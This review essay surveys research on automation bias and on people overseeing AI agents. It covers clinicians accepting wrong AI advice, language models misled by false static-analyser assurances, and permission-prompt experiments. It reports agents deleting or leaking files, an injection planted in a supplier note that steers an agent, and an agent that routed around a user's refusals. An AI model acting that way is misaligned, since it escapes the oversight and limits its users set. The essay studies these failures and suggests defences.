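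*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports a pilot study of whether people who distrust a recommendation go on to reject it. Fifty-nine nurses and nine physicians each accepted or rejected AI recommendations for 21 fictional patients. Ten recommendations were correct and 11 were wrong. Participants rated their trust in each one before learning whether it was correct, and gained or lost ten points for each decision.

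Participants accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and about 84% of correct ones. They also trusted the wrong ones less, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. So they could tell the two apart to some extent, but they tended to accept recommendations. Overall, they accepted 66% when only 48% were correct, although they received feedback after every case.

People can accept advice they trust less for several reasons. The nurses and physicians had to accept or reject the recommendation as it stood, and those who doubted it might have had no better diagnosis in mind. Most of the sample were nurses, whose main job is not diagnosis. The study did not ask anyone to diagnose the patients without AI, so the 50% could reflect the difficulty of the cases as much as deference to the machine.

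In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (Patton, Wickens and colleagues, 2023), 126 participants steered a ship on a screen and tried to work out which of six other ships was hunting or shadowing them. This was hard to do alone because all the ships sometimes moved at random, so participants had to remember many moves. In earlier studies, people without help had been right about half the time. An aid that highlighted the most suspicious ship raised accuracy to 75%.

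The highlight was on the correct ship in 87% of trials. When it was on the wrong ship, participants still chose that ship 71% of the time. Some would probably have chosen it anyway, because the algorithm was most likely to be wrong when a harmless ship moved like a hostile one. But random choices among the six ships would have matched the highlight only 17% of the time, so the 71% rate suggests that the aid strongly influenced participants.

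### Experiments with lower rates of error

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a patient chart, a vital-signs monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. The doctors chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. They then saw an AI's recommended doses and said whether they would stop the AI if it were about to give those doses automatically.

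The doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, and in 92% of the unsafe cases they would have either stopped the AI or asked for a senior opinion. In some cases the "nurse" then argued for the unsafe dose, but changed the doctor's mind only 5% of the time.

The study's conditions made it easier for the doctors to reject unsafe doses. Those doses were extremely high or low, the doctors were not in a hurry, and the researchers had told them that the AI was not yet tested on new patients. The doctors might have accepted less extreme errors more often. A doctor who said they would stop a dose could also still be influenced by it. The doctors moved their own doses towards the AI's, and the fraction of the gap they closed did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice.

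*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) also found lower rates in a comparison of military cadets with the public. The 236 cadets, from the US Army's academy at West Point, had to decide whether an aircraft was their own side's or an enemy's from the shape of its wings and tail. They answered, received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The comparison group was 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

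In the easier rounds, where people could see enough to find the right answer, the public followed wrong AI advice in 9.0% of all trials with AI advice, and the cadets did so in 3.9%. These percentages understate the problem because they include trials in which the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, the public followed it in an estimated 18.2% of trials and the cadets in 8.3%, after adjustment.

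Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI could explain the difference, though they say they can't prove it. The difference could also arise because the cadets were better at the task. They were right in 77% of practice rounds and the public in 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The analysis adjusted for practice accuracy, but five practice rounds give only a rough measure of a person's skill.

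The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been tested extensively as when told it was still in testing (8.5% against 4.6%), while the public changed theirs at almost the same rate in both cases. Neither group changed its answers significantly more often for an AI than for a human analyst, which is further evidence against the idea that people defer because they think machines are superior.

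Large screening trials suggest that any automation bias can be small compared with an aid's benefits. Sánchez summarises MASAI, a Swedish trial that assigned about 106,000 women to standard mammogram reading by two radiologists or to reading supported by AI. The AI-supported readers found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group. If they had missed many cancers because the AI didn't flag them, more cancers should have appeared between screening rounds. The rate of such cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign of harm.

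### When people ignore good advice

People who follow wrong advice may also reject correct advice. In the ship experiment, participants with the aid were right 75% of the time, compared with 87% for the aid alone. The agreement rates imply that they followed a wrong highlight in about 9% of trials and rejected a correct one in roughly another 9%. Telling them to trust the aid more would have led them to reject fewer correct highlights but follow more wrong ones. Similarly, the intensive-care doctors would have stopped 29% of the safe recommendations.

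The gap can be much larger in open-ended work. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 physicians worked through complex written cases, and a randomly chosen half of the physicians could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual resources. According to Sánchez's summary, the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have asked it poor questions, held on to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them, but the trial did not test these explanations.

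Choudhury and colleagues also cite a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who relied more on correct AI advice than on wrong advice but generally preferred their own judgement. Underuse is harder to interpret in the figures from Kahn and colleagues, who report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of all trials. Since only about half of the advice was correct, that would mean people rejected nearly 90% of the correct advice. The count probably includes trials in which the advice matched the person's first answer, leaving nothing to change.

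A single agreement rate therefore can't show whether people are using an aid well. The shop's engineers might approve 90% of the agent's proposals. That would be good if the 10% they rejected were the bad ones, but if they approved 90% of the good proposals and 90% of the bad ones, their review would add almost nothing.

### What explains the differences?

The experiments measured different things, so the last column of the table is only a rough guide.

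| Study | Task | Share of advice that was wrong | Did people answer first? | Result when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Rating mammograms | 30% | No | 55% to 80% of ratings wrong |
| Patton and colleagues | Finding a hostile ship | 13% | No | 71% agreed with the aid |
| Choudhury and colleagues | Judging a diagnosis | 52% | No | 50% accepted it |
| Kahn and colleagues | Identifying aircraft | About 50% | Yes | 18% (public) and 8% (cadets) switched to it |
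| Festor and colleagues | Choosing drug doses | 33% | Yes | 17% would not have stopped it |

The two studies with the lowest rates asked people to answer before they saw the advice. People could then compare the advice with their own answer, and accepting it no longer saved them much effort. But this order also changes what the researchers count. Kahn and colleagues count only people who abandoned an answer, while Patton and colleagues also count those who would have made the same mistake without the advice. Some of the difference in rates therefore comes from how the studies define them.

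The share of wrong advice does not explain the pattern, but all of these shares are high, which could make the results too optimistic about real systems. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. An engineer whose agent has been right 200 times in a row has less reason to check its next proposal than a nurse who has just watched the AI fail on every second patient.

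**Experience** gives some protection against accepting wrong flags. Very experienced radiologists gave more than twice as many correct ratings as inexperienced ones when the suggestion was wrong, although they were hardly better when it was right. More experienced pathologists gave the AI's estimates less weight. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, reports an odds ratio for error of 0.09 with more advanced training. If the less advanced residents had erred in half of the cases, the more advanced ones would have erred in about 8%. The exact figure is uncertain because the sample is so small. In the intensive-care simulation, by contrast, senior doctors stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations and juniors 79%, not a significant difference. When an error is obvious to a junior doctor, further experience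 may add little. The juniors also asked for a second opinion far more often (70% against 28%).

Using an aid may also erode the skill people need to catch its mistakes. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who look for growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In procedures without AI, they found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before their clinics introduced an AI aid and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two three-month periods without a control group, so differences in the patients or the season could explain the drop. Participants in the ship experiment also did worse after the aid was removed than before it was introduced, but only two trials tested this.

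There is less evidence that **explanations** help. Half of the participants in the ship experiment saw the aid's reason, for example that a ship had been shadowing them for 13 of the last 15 moves. They trusted the aid more than the other half did (5.5 out of 7, compared with 5.0) but were no more accurate. They agreed with 74% of its wrong choices, compared with 68% for those without explanations, but this difference could be due to chance. The intensive-care doctors looked more at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but did not spend more time on the explanations or go back to the chart and monitor. They seem to have recognised a bad dose from what they already knew.

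An explanation can help if it makes the advice easier to check. A link to the log line that shows memory filling up lets an engineer confirm the shop agent's diagnosis in seconds. A fluent paragraph about why memory is probably the cause gives the engineer more to read but no new way to check the diagnosis.

**Workload** has mixed effects. In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, experts under time pressure did not abandon correct estimates for wrong advice more often, but the resulting errors were larger and they gave the AI's figure more weight. Rosbach and colleagues cite one earlier study in which people relied more on automation under time pressure and another in which they relied on it less. In Choudhury and colleagues' pilot, participants with a 45-second limit accepted 51% of wrong recommendations and those without a limit accepted 49%, though the two groups saw different cases. A second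 task may matter more than a deadline. In Manzey and colleagues' chemical-plant experiments, students checked fewer alarms when they had an extra task.

**Difficulty of checking** is the most promising explanation. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that people defer more to an algorithm when its output is harder to verify. This fits the table fairly well. An extreme drug dose is easy to recognise, and the features of an aircraft are visible. Checking a suggested mammogram rating or diagnosis means redoing most of the original work. The hostile ship was even harder to check because the evidence was a series of past moves that were no longer on the screen.

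Sánchez makes a similar argument about the benefits of AI. A radiologist can look at a marked spot and decide whether it matters, whereas checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis. This could explain why AI helped in screening but not in Goh and colleagues' trial. It is still a hypothesis because the studies differ in much more than the effort of checking. A direct test would give people the same advice on the same cases and vary only how long the advice takes to verify.

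Even an easy check does not help if people see no reason to make it. Many students in the chemical-plant study skipped a quick check when their alarms were nearly always right, which may have been reasonable because checking took time from their other work. The word "bias" fits best when someone skips a check whose expected benefit outweighs the time and effort it takes.

### When the operator is a language model

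AI agents can also accept wrong flags. Liu and Gao (2026) tested this in *Trusting the Tool* with language models that audit code for security flaws. Many companies give such models the output of a static analyser, which inspects code without running it. The analyser may report that a check is missing or that one is present, and either report can be wrong.

Liu and Gao took pairs of functions from real software, one with a known flaw and one with the flaw fixed, and wrote an analyser that produced notes about them. For some flawed functions, they replaced the true notes with a false assurance, such as a claim that line 12 checks a value when it doesn't. For some fixed functions, they added a false alarm saying that the new check was missing or did not work. A model could refute either claim by reading the function. The study covered 916 pairs, 11 model configurations from four companies and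 16,572 audits.

False assurances did more harm than false alarms. DeepSeek's deepseek-chat recognised 75% of the flawed functions with true notes, but 64% with false assurances about the same operations. Liu and Gao later tested seven models, four of which lost between 13 and 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly reduce any model's accuracy. They helped deepseek-chat, which correctly cleared 79% of the fixed functions with a false alarm and 67% with true notes, because the alarm led it to look for the supposedly missing check, which it usually found.

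Accuracy alone can hide this pattern, because a model that calls nearly every function unsafe has little room to move further in that direction. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each false note moved the verdicts towards its own claim, compared with true notes about the same operations:

asymmetry = (rise in "safe" verdicts after false assurances) − (rise in "vulnerable" verdicts after false alarms)

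The asymmetry would be zero if models followed both kinds of claim equally. For the seven later models, false assurances raised the share of "safe" verdicts by 11 points on average, while false alarms lowered the share of "vulnerable" verdicts by 6 points. The average asymmetry was 16 points (95% confidence interval 10 to 24), and it was positive for six of the seven models. Liu and Gao chose this hypothesis before running these models but made the record public only afterwards.

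The models often failed to check assurances they could refute. During audits, deepseek-chat disputed at least 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it only to check each claim, it refuted 79% of the false claims in the alarms and 76% of those in the assurances. Difficulty may still explain part of the gap in the audits, because confirming that a check is absent requires reading more code than finding one that is present. Deepseek-chat refuted every false claim about a function in 48 of 57 cases for alarms and 36 of 57 for assurances.

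The size of the effect varied. Alibaba's qwen-plus seemed unaffected by false assurances in the first set of functions, but its recognition of flaws fell by 11 points in a later set. The six-point drop for deepseek-chat in that set could have been chance. The models saw one function at a time, with notes from an analyser built for the experiment, and most ran with extended reasoning switched off. An agent that runs the code or opens other files might catch more of the false assurances.

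The breast-screening readers made a similar mistake when they looked less carefully at images the AI had not marked. In the shop, the agent on call may investigate every alarm thoroughly but trust a status page that lists the new release as healthy. If that status is wrong, the agent could close the incident without examining the release that caused it.

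## How well do people supervise AI agents through approval prompts?

In three experiments, people who reviewed an AI agent's requests approved between 24% and 86% of the ones they should have refused. The rate was lowest in a group where the prompts explained the history behind each request and half the requests were bad. It was highest among testers who each saw only one bad request in a session of ordinary ones.

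According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code in Manual mode asks for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or use the network. This used to be the default, but current versions start terminal sessions in auto mode, Anthropic's automated permission gate. Anthropic justified the change partly with an experiment that compared the gate with people.

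### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic published the experiment in August 2026. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew the session was an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through the session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic also tested auto mode on the same commands.

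| | Gate blocked | Gate allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the gate blocked 89%. If every command had needed approval from both, 943 of the dangerous commands, or 89.6%, would have been stopped, so the testers added almost nothing to the gate. They blocked only 5% of the dangerous commands that the gate allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

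About 17% of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session blocked it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The gate's blocking rate stayed the same throughout. Approval fatigue could explain the testers' decline, but so could differences between the two groups. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates describe different people, and those who click quickly may be more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt.

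Testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in the session, so fatigue within the session can't explain most of the misses. They caught only about 17%, while the exhausted reviewer in Turan's simulation still catches 20%.

### What the experiment leaves open

Anthropic sells the product that did better in the comparison, but a gap of 75 percentage points is too wide for minor design choices to explain. The 13.6% figure may still not apply to developers at work, because the testers were not working on their own projects and a destructive command could not damage anything they cared about. Testers who assumed the test environment was disposable had little reason to stop such a command. On the other hand, people who know they are taking part in an evaluation might take more care than usual.

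Showing each tester only one dangerous command was realistic, since harmful requests are also rare in ordinary use. But one decision per person can't show whether some testers are consistently more careful than others. The overall result would be about the same if one tester in seven read every prompt and the others read none, or if every tester read about one prompt in seven. An employer could look for careful reviewers in the first case, but choosing different reviewers would not help in the second.

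Anthropic reports no false-block rate for the ordinary prompts in these sessions, either for the testers or for the gate. That rate matters because a gate that refused everything would have scored 100%. Auto mode doesn't refuse everything, but its false-block rate varies widely from test to test. As a rough guide, if the testers refused 3% of harmless prompts, as Claude Code users do overall, seeing a dangerous command raised their refusal rate only from 3% to 14%.

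The commands were also clearly dangerous, so the experiment doesn't show whether people or the gate would do better on requests with unclear limits. Outside researchers found the gate's decisions on such requests close to guesswork. A developer who knows which files belong to a colleague might catch an error that the gate can't detect.

The day after Anthropic published its main finding, Willison (2026), an independent software developer, agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not make them behave safely. But he pointed out that the gate still missed 11% of the commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the company's claims about attacks that plant instructions in web pages and files. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

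### What a 97% approval rate can show

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported in March. The company takes the high rate as a sign that many users click by reflex, while accepting that most of the requests are probably safe. The rate alone can't separate these explanations. For a base rate *b*, recall *R* and false-block rate *F*,

approval rate = 1 − *bR* − (1 − *b*)*F*.

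Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 requests are harmful. A reviewer who refuses 3% of requests at random would catch about three of the harmful ones. A careful reviewer might catch all 100 and also refuse 30,000 harmless requests because the agent chose a clumsy method. Both reviewers approve about 97% of requests. When harm is this rare, the approval rate depends almost entirely on how often reviewers refuse harmless requests.

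Anthropic contrasts the 3% of prompts that users refuse with the 39% of plans they reject before the agent starts work. Users clearly do object when they see something they disagree with, but the higher rate for plans could arise because each plan covers many decisions. If a plan had 16 steps, each with an independent 3% chance of drawing an objection, users would reject 39% of plans without giving any step more care than they give a prompt. Many of the rejections may also concern the software's design rather than its safety.

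Plans are also easier to judge than single commands. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, finds that plans and previews of file changes give people the most information. Prompts for single commands, the most common kind in commercial products, give the least and often show only the raw command on one line.

Users' settings are better evidence that many people find the prompts a burden:

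- A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off.
- 62% of users have at some point switched the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.
- As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

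Most of these rules are very broad. Anthropic says that 5% of users allow any shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. The approval rate counts only the prompts that appear, so it excludes every action these settings let through. A user with a 97% approval rate may review only a small part of what the agent does. Switching prompts off can still be reasonable, for instance in an isolated environment that contains nothing valuable, but the figures don't show how many sessions ran in one.

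### Flagged sessions and production changes

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use, looking at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant damage at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. The agent caused serious harm that nobody had explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

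Users choose their own mode, so the comparison was not randomised. Developers who handle live systems may be more likely to keep manual approval, and their agents have more opportunity to cause serious harm. Auto mode also lets agents run for longer, and longer sessions might well attract more flags from the safety systems. If those systems flagged auto-mode sessions 2.6 times as often as manual-approval sessions, the two modes would have the same rate of serious harm per session.

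Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that serve real customers. This seems to conflict with an experiment in which people missed 86% of dangerous commands. Engineers plausibly read a few labelled production changes more closely than testers read their fiftieth routine prompt, which would help explain the recommendation, but the experiment did not test this.

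### Tests with more frequent bad requests

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, measured both kinds of error on the same prompts. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were needed for the assigned tasks. The other seven went beyond them, for example by reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

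The 34 participants who were asked to approve or reject every action approved 94% of the necessary actions and 40% of the overreaching ones, so they could clearly tell the two apart. The prompts were in plain language and took them about eight seconds each. Some of the approvals of overreaching actions may not have been mistakes. Participants approved one such action, a call to the airport to confirm the flight, 88% of the time, probably because they found it helpful. Excluding that call, they approved 32% of the overreaching actions.

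Removing routine prompts did not make people stricter. For another 44 participants, a model automatically approved eight harmless actions and left the other ten, seven of which were overreach, for the participants to decide. They approved 46% of the overreach. A third group wrote standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, but chose "ask me" for 81% of the rules. When they were prompted about overreach, they approved 67% of it. Yan stresses that these prompts were not a random sample, because each participant's own rules determined which ones they saw.

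Yan's participants did far better than Anthropic's testers, but the studies differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to any one cause. In Yan's study, overreach made up 39% of the requests, the prompts used everyday words, and the session ended after 18 actions, before fatigue had much time to build up. Participants had nothing real at stake in either study.

### What the prompt leaves out

A person can read an approval prompt attentively and still lack the facts needed to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note mislead the agent, which copies the raw invoices into a file called report.csv and asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so only the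 file's history shows that the request breaks the user's rule.

Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers one of four kinds of prompt. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The same, plus the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
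| The same, plus the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

From the top row to the bottom, approval of unsafe requests fell by 31 percentage points and approval of safe ones by only six, so most of the improvement came from people judging requests better rather than rejecting more of everything. Adding information accounted for most of the improvement. Rearranging the same facts around the action's effect may have helped further, but each group had 20 people, so the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance.

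Better information takes longer to read. At 100 prompts a day, the short description would take 27 minutes and the fullest prompt 55. The volunteers judged only 12 requests and knew that this was their whole task. A developer busy with other work might stop reading long prompts sooner than short ones, and the extra information would then help less.

Incident reports suggest that missing information also matters outside the laboratory. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of agents that had damaged, deleted or leaked files, or could have done so. Inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions run without approval, and in 31, some of which overlap with the 80, the prompt gave too little information, for example by naming a setup script but not what it would do. One user turned off deletion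 protection so that an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

These counts are weak evidence of how often approval fails, because nobody files a report when a prompt prevents the damage, and we can't tell from the reports how many sessions passed without trouble. Zhong and colleagues also have no category for a clear prompt that the user didn't read, the failure that Anthropic staged in its experiment. Failures by the software that runs the agents contributed to 218 reports, more than failures by users did.

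### How practitioners decide

Many practitioners admit that they don't read every request. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, about 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skim them and 21% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click every ten seconds defeats the purpose of working faster.

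Respondents use rules of thumb rather than assessing each request in full. About 77% look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% do so when a request is unexpected. These are sensible ways to ration attention, but read-only access can also do harm. Nearly all respondents (98%) were more willing to grant it, even though reading a password file is enough to expose the password. Leaked secrets accounted for 17% of the harmful operations that Zhong and colleagues classified.

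Salerno and colleagues warn software makers against treating repeated approval as a preference. A developer who approves the same kind of command 30 times before a deadline may be tired or in a hurry, and a tool that learned from those approvals would turn a lapse of attention into a standing rule. Refusals can be ambiguous too. One interviewee turned down several requests, and the agent then stopped asking and continued with a different approach. He couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the limits he had tried to set.

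Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't necessarily review its actions as carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The difference could be due to chance. A single type was enough to be counted, and the figures for individual types were lower, from 21% for reading sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services. Reviewing the code can't make up for approving actions without close review, because a command that leaks a password may leave no trace in the code.

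Developers who knew about the risks did not report being more careful either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% said they often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. Heavy users may hear of more problems and see more prompts, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. These answers are all self-reported, and developers who know the risks may also be more willing to admit their lapses.

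Users also do some of their supervision outside the prompts. Wu and colleagues cite records of Claude Code sessions in which experienced users allowed automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. In their own survey, 57% of developers said they watch the agent's output and step in when necessary. A developer who is watching can catch an agent that has misunderstood the task, but may be too late to stop a command that deletes a database in a second.

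### Confidence in the wrong check

Even people who have the time and desire to check an agent's work may look for the wrong thing. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The participants reviewed finished code rather than permission prompts. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but contained a hidden defect. Participants had been warned that those checks covered only basic functions.

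Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which there were usable results. The rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, but their confidence hardly varied. In 79% of the cases where they left a defect in place, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at four or five out of five. Seeing their results halfway through did not make their confidence more accurate. More skilled programmers found more defects, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

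In one task, the agent had to total a customer's charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again would not reveal this, and nor would a test with a cancelled charge. A charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each of the 71 reviews got:

| Where the review ended | Reviews |
|---|---|
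| No check beyond the automatic one | 6 |
| Only a general check, such as asking the agent to look again | 23 |
| A specific check for a different problem | 5 |
| A check that exposed the defect, but the person misread the result | 5 |
| The person recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Defect fixed | 28 |

Only six of the 43 failures involved no extra effort. In 28 others, the person made a check that could not have revealed the defect, so counting checks would have made most of the failed reviews look diligent. Time was a better indicator of success. Successful reviews took 10.8 minutes on average and unsuccessful ones 5.8, although part of the extra time was presumably spent fixing the defect.

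People may pay closer attention after a visible failure, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed its automatic checks, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. This is weak evidence, because the 11 cases came from only six people. It is consistent with the low rate in Anthropic's experiment, where the dangerous command followed a series of ordinary ones.

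A better display of the agent's work can raise confidence without raising accuracy. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, one participant believed a log that listed three items in a shopping basket that held two. For the last study, the researchers built a display showing the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident in the agent's answer. Across the studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often did so because the agent's steps had seemed reasonable.

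### Attention, information or evidence?

With routine prompts, the first problem is probably inattention. Anthropic's testers approved commands whose danger was visible on the screen, and a fuller prompt can't help someone who doesn't read it. But attention alone is not enough. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers had little to do except judge requests, yet they still approved more than half of the unsafe ones when given a short description. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study had the code and requirements in front of them, and mostly failed because they gathered evidence irrelevant to the defect.

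All three failures could lead the online shop's engineer to approve a useless restart of the payment servers. A tired engineer may press Approve without reading. One who reads the message learns that memory use is high, but not that a new release went out that afternoon. A more careful engineer may open the memory graph, confirm that memory use is high, and approve the restart with confidence. But memory use would look just as high whether the cause was a passing surge in traffic or the faulty release. To tell which it was, the engineer would have to check whether memory use began to climb when the release went live.

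## Which changes help people respond to flags correctly?

Remedies can change the alert, the number of alerts that reach a person, or what the person does with them, and each can create a new kind of miss. Ranking security alerts by risk has worked well on test data, and graded alarms have helped people in laboratory studies. AI triage, in which a model reviews alerts before people do, has produced results ranging from very good to worse than chance. There is less evidence for most changes to the reviewer's task.

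### Graded alarms

An ordinary alarm shows that a score passed the threshold, but not by how much. A graded alarm gives some indication of how far, for example by showing amber for a possible fault and red for a probable one. Suppose the shop divides its 278 flags into 60 red ones, of which 48 are correct, and 218 amber ones, of which 32 are correct. Precision is then 80% for red flags and 15% for amber ones, compared with 29% for all flags together. The detector finds no more faults than before, but an engineer has good reason to respond to a red flag immediately, even at night, and can leave an amber one until the current job is done.

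In 2014, Rebecca Wiczorek and Dietrich Manzey compared graded and ordinary alarms in an experiment that also gave people a second task. People with graded alarms trusted the system more, complied with more of its alarms and did better at both tasks. People responded better to both kinds of alarm when they could check alerts against the underlying data. Checking worsened performance on the second task only with ordinary alarms, probably because people with graded alarms saved their checks for the doubtful cases.

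The risk is that engineers start to ignore amber flags. In the shop, 32 of the 80 faults that the detector finds are amber, so an engineer who never opens amber flags lowers recall from 80% to 48%. The grades can also become wrong when the base rate changes, since a score that indicated a probable fault during a month of bad releases may indicate an unlikely one in a quiet month.

### Telling people the false-alarm rate

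Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, asked 70 novices to look for mines in sonar images of the seabed. An automated aid drew boxes around suspected mines. The aid was right on 83% of images at both of its settings. At the lower setting, it raised false alarms on 12% of the images without a mine and missed 22% of the mines. At the higher setting, it raised false alarms on 24% and missed 10%. The researchers told half the participants about the false-alarm rate before each block.

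Telling participants the rate increased their trust in the aid, although the aid didn't improve their accuracy. Participants averaged 84% accuracy in their second block without the aid, and 81% and 82% with it. Informed participants also kept almost the same standard of evidence at both settings, while uninformed participants became readier to report a mine when the aid raised more false alarms. But knowing the rate did not significantly improve participants' ability to find mines.

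The experiment was a weak test of disclosure because the aid's precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, barely changed. Half the images contained a mine, so precision was 87% at the lower false-alarm setting and 79% at the higher one. The script also told participants that false alarms would occur on 12% or 24% of trials, but these were percentages of the mine-free images only. Knocton and colleagues suggest that precision may be more useful to disclose when the danger is rare. The shop's engineers would learn little from hearing that the false-alarm rate is 2%, but hearing that seven in ten flags are false would tell them what to expect. That number could also encourage them to ignore the flags, so they also need to know the consequences of a miss and have a quick way to check.

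### Combining weak signals

A crashing document reader, a new user account and a burst of outgoing traffic may each be harmless, but all three on one computer in a day could mean an intrusion. Risk-based alerting adds up such signals for each computer or user and notifies an analyst only when the total is high. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) turned the method into a ranking, so that analysts can start with the riskiest alert and stop when they run out of time.

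Their score is a weighted average of five simple measures. An alert scores higher if its rule has a high severity level, if many alerts or many different types of alert occur around the same time on the same machine, if its type is rare, and if it doesn't recur on a regular schedule. The variety of alert types was the best single measure. For each of eight datasets, Uetz and colleagues derived the weights from the other seven. The table shows results for the two datasets in which attacks were rarest, assuming a team can review only the top tenth of its alerts.

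| | Network alerts, simulated small company | Windows alerts, simulated larger company |
|---|---|---|
| All alerts | 9,186 | 1,819 |
| True alerts | 44 | 51 |
| True alerts in a random tenth | 4.4 | 5.1 |
| In the top tenth by severity | 28.6 | 7.7 |
| In the top tenth by combined risk | 43 | 50 |
| Precision in the top tenth by combined risk | 5% | 27% |

The ranking cut the workload by 90% and lost one true alert in each case. But 19 of every 20 alerts left in the first queue were false, so an analyst might distrust the alerts nearly as much as before. Uetz and colleagues did not test any analysts, and they call for studies that do.

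The best version of the score also requires waiting, because it uses alerts from before and after the one it is ranking. The delay is about 30 minutes for the most heavily weighted measure. When the score used only earlier alerts, its average chance of ranking a true alert above a false one fell from 92% to 75%, compared with 72% for severity alone. Uetz and colleagues describe this drop as manageable, but it removes most of the score's advantage over severity. The chance hardly fell for the small company's network alerts, but it fell to 60% for the larger company's Windows alerts.

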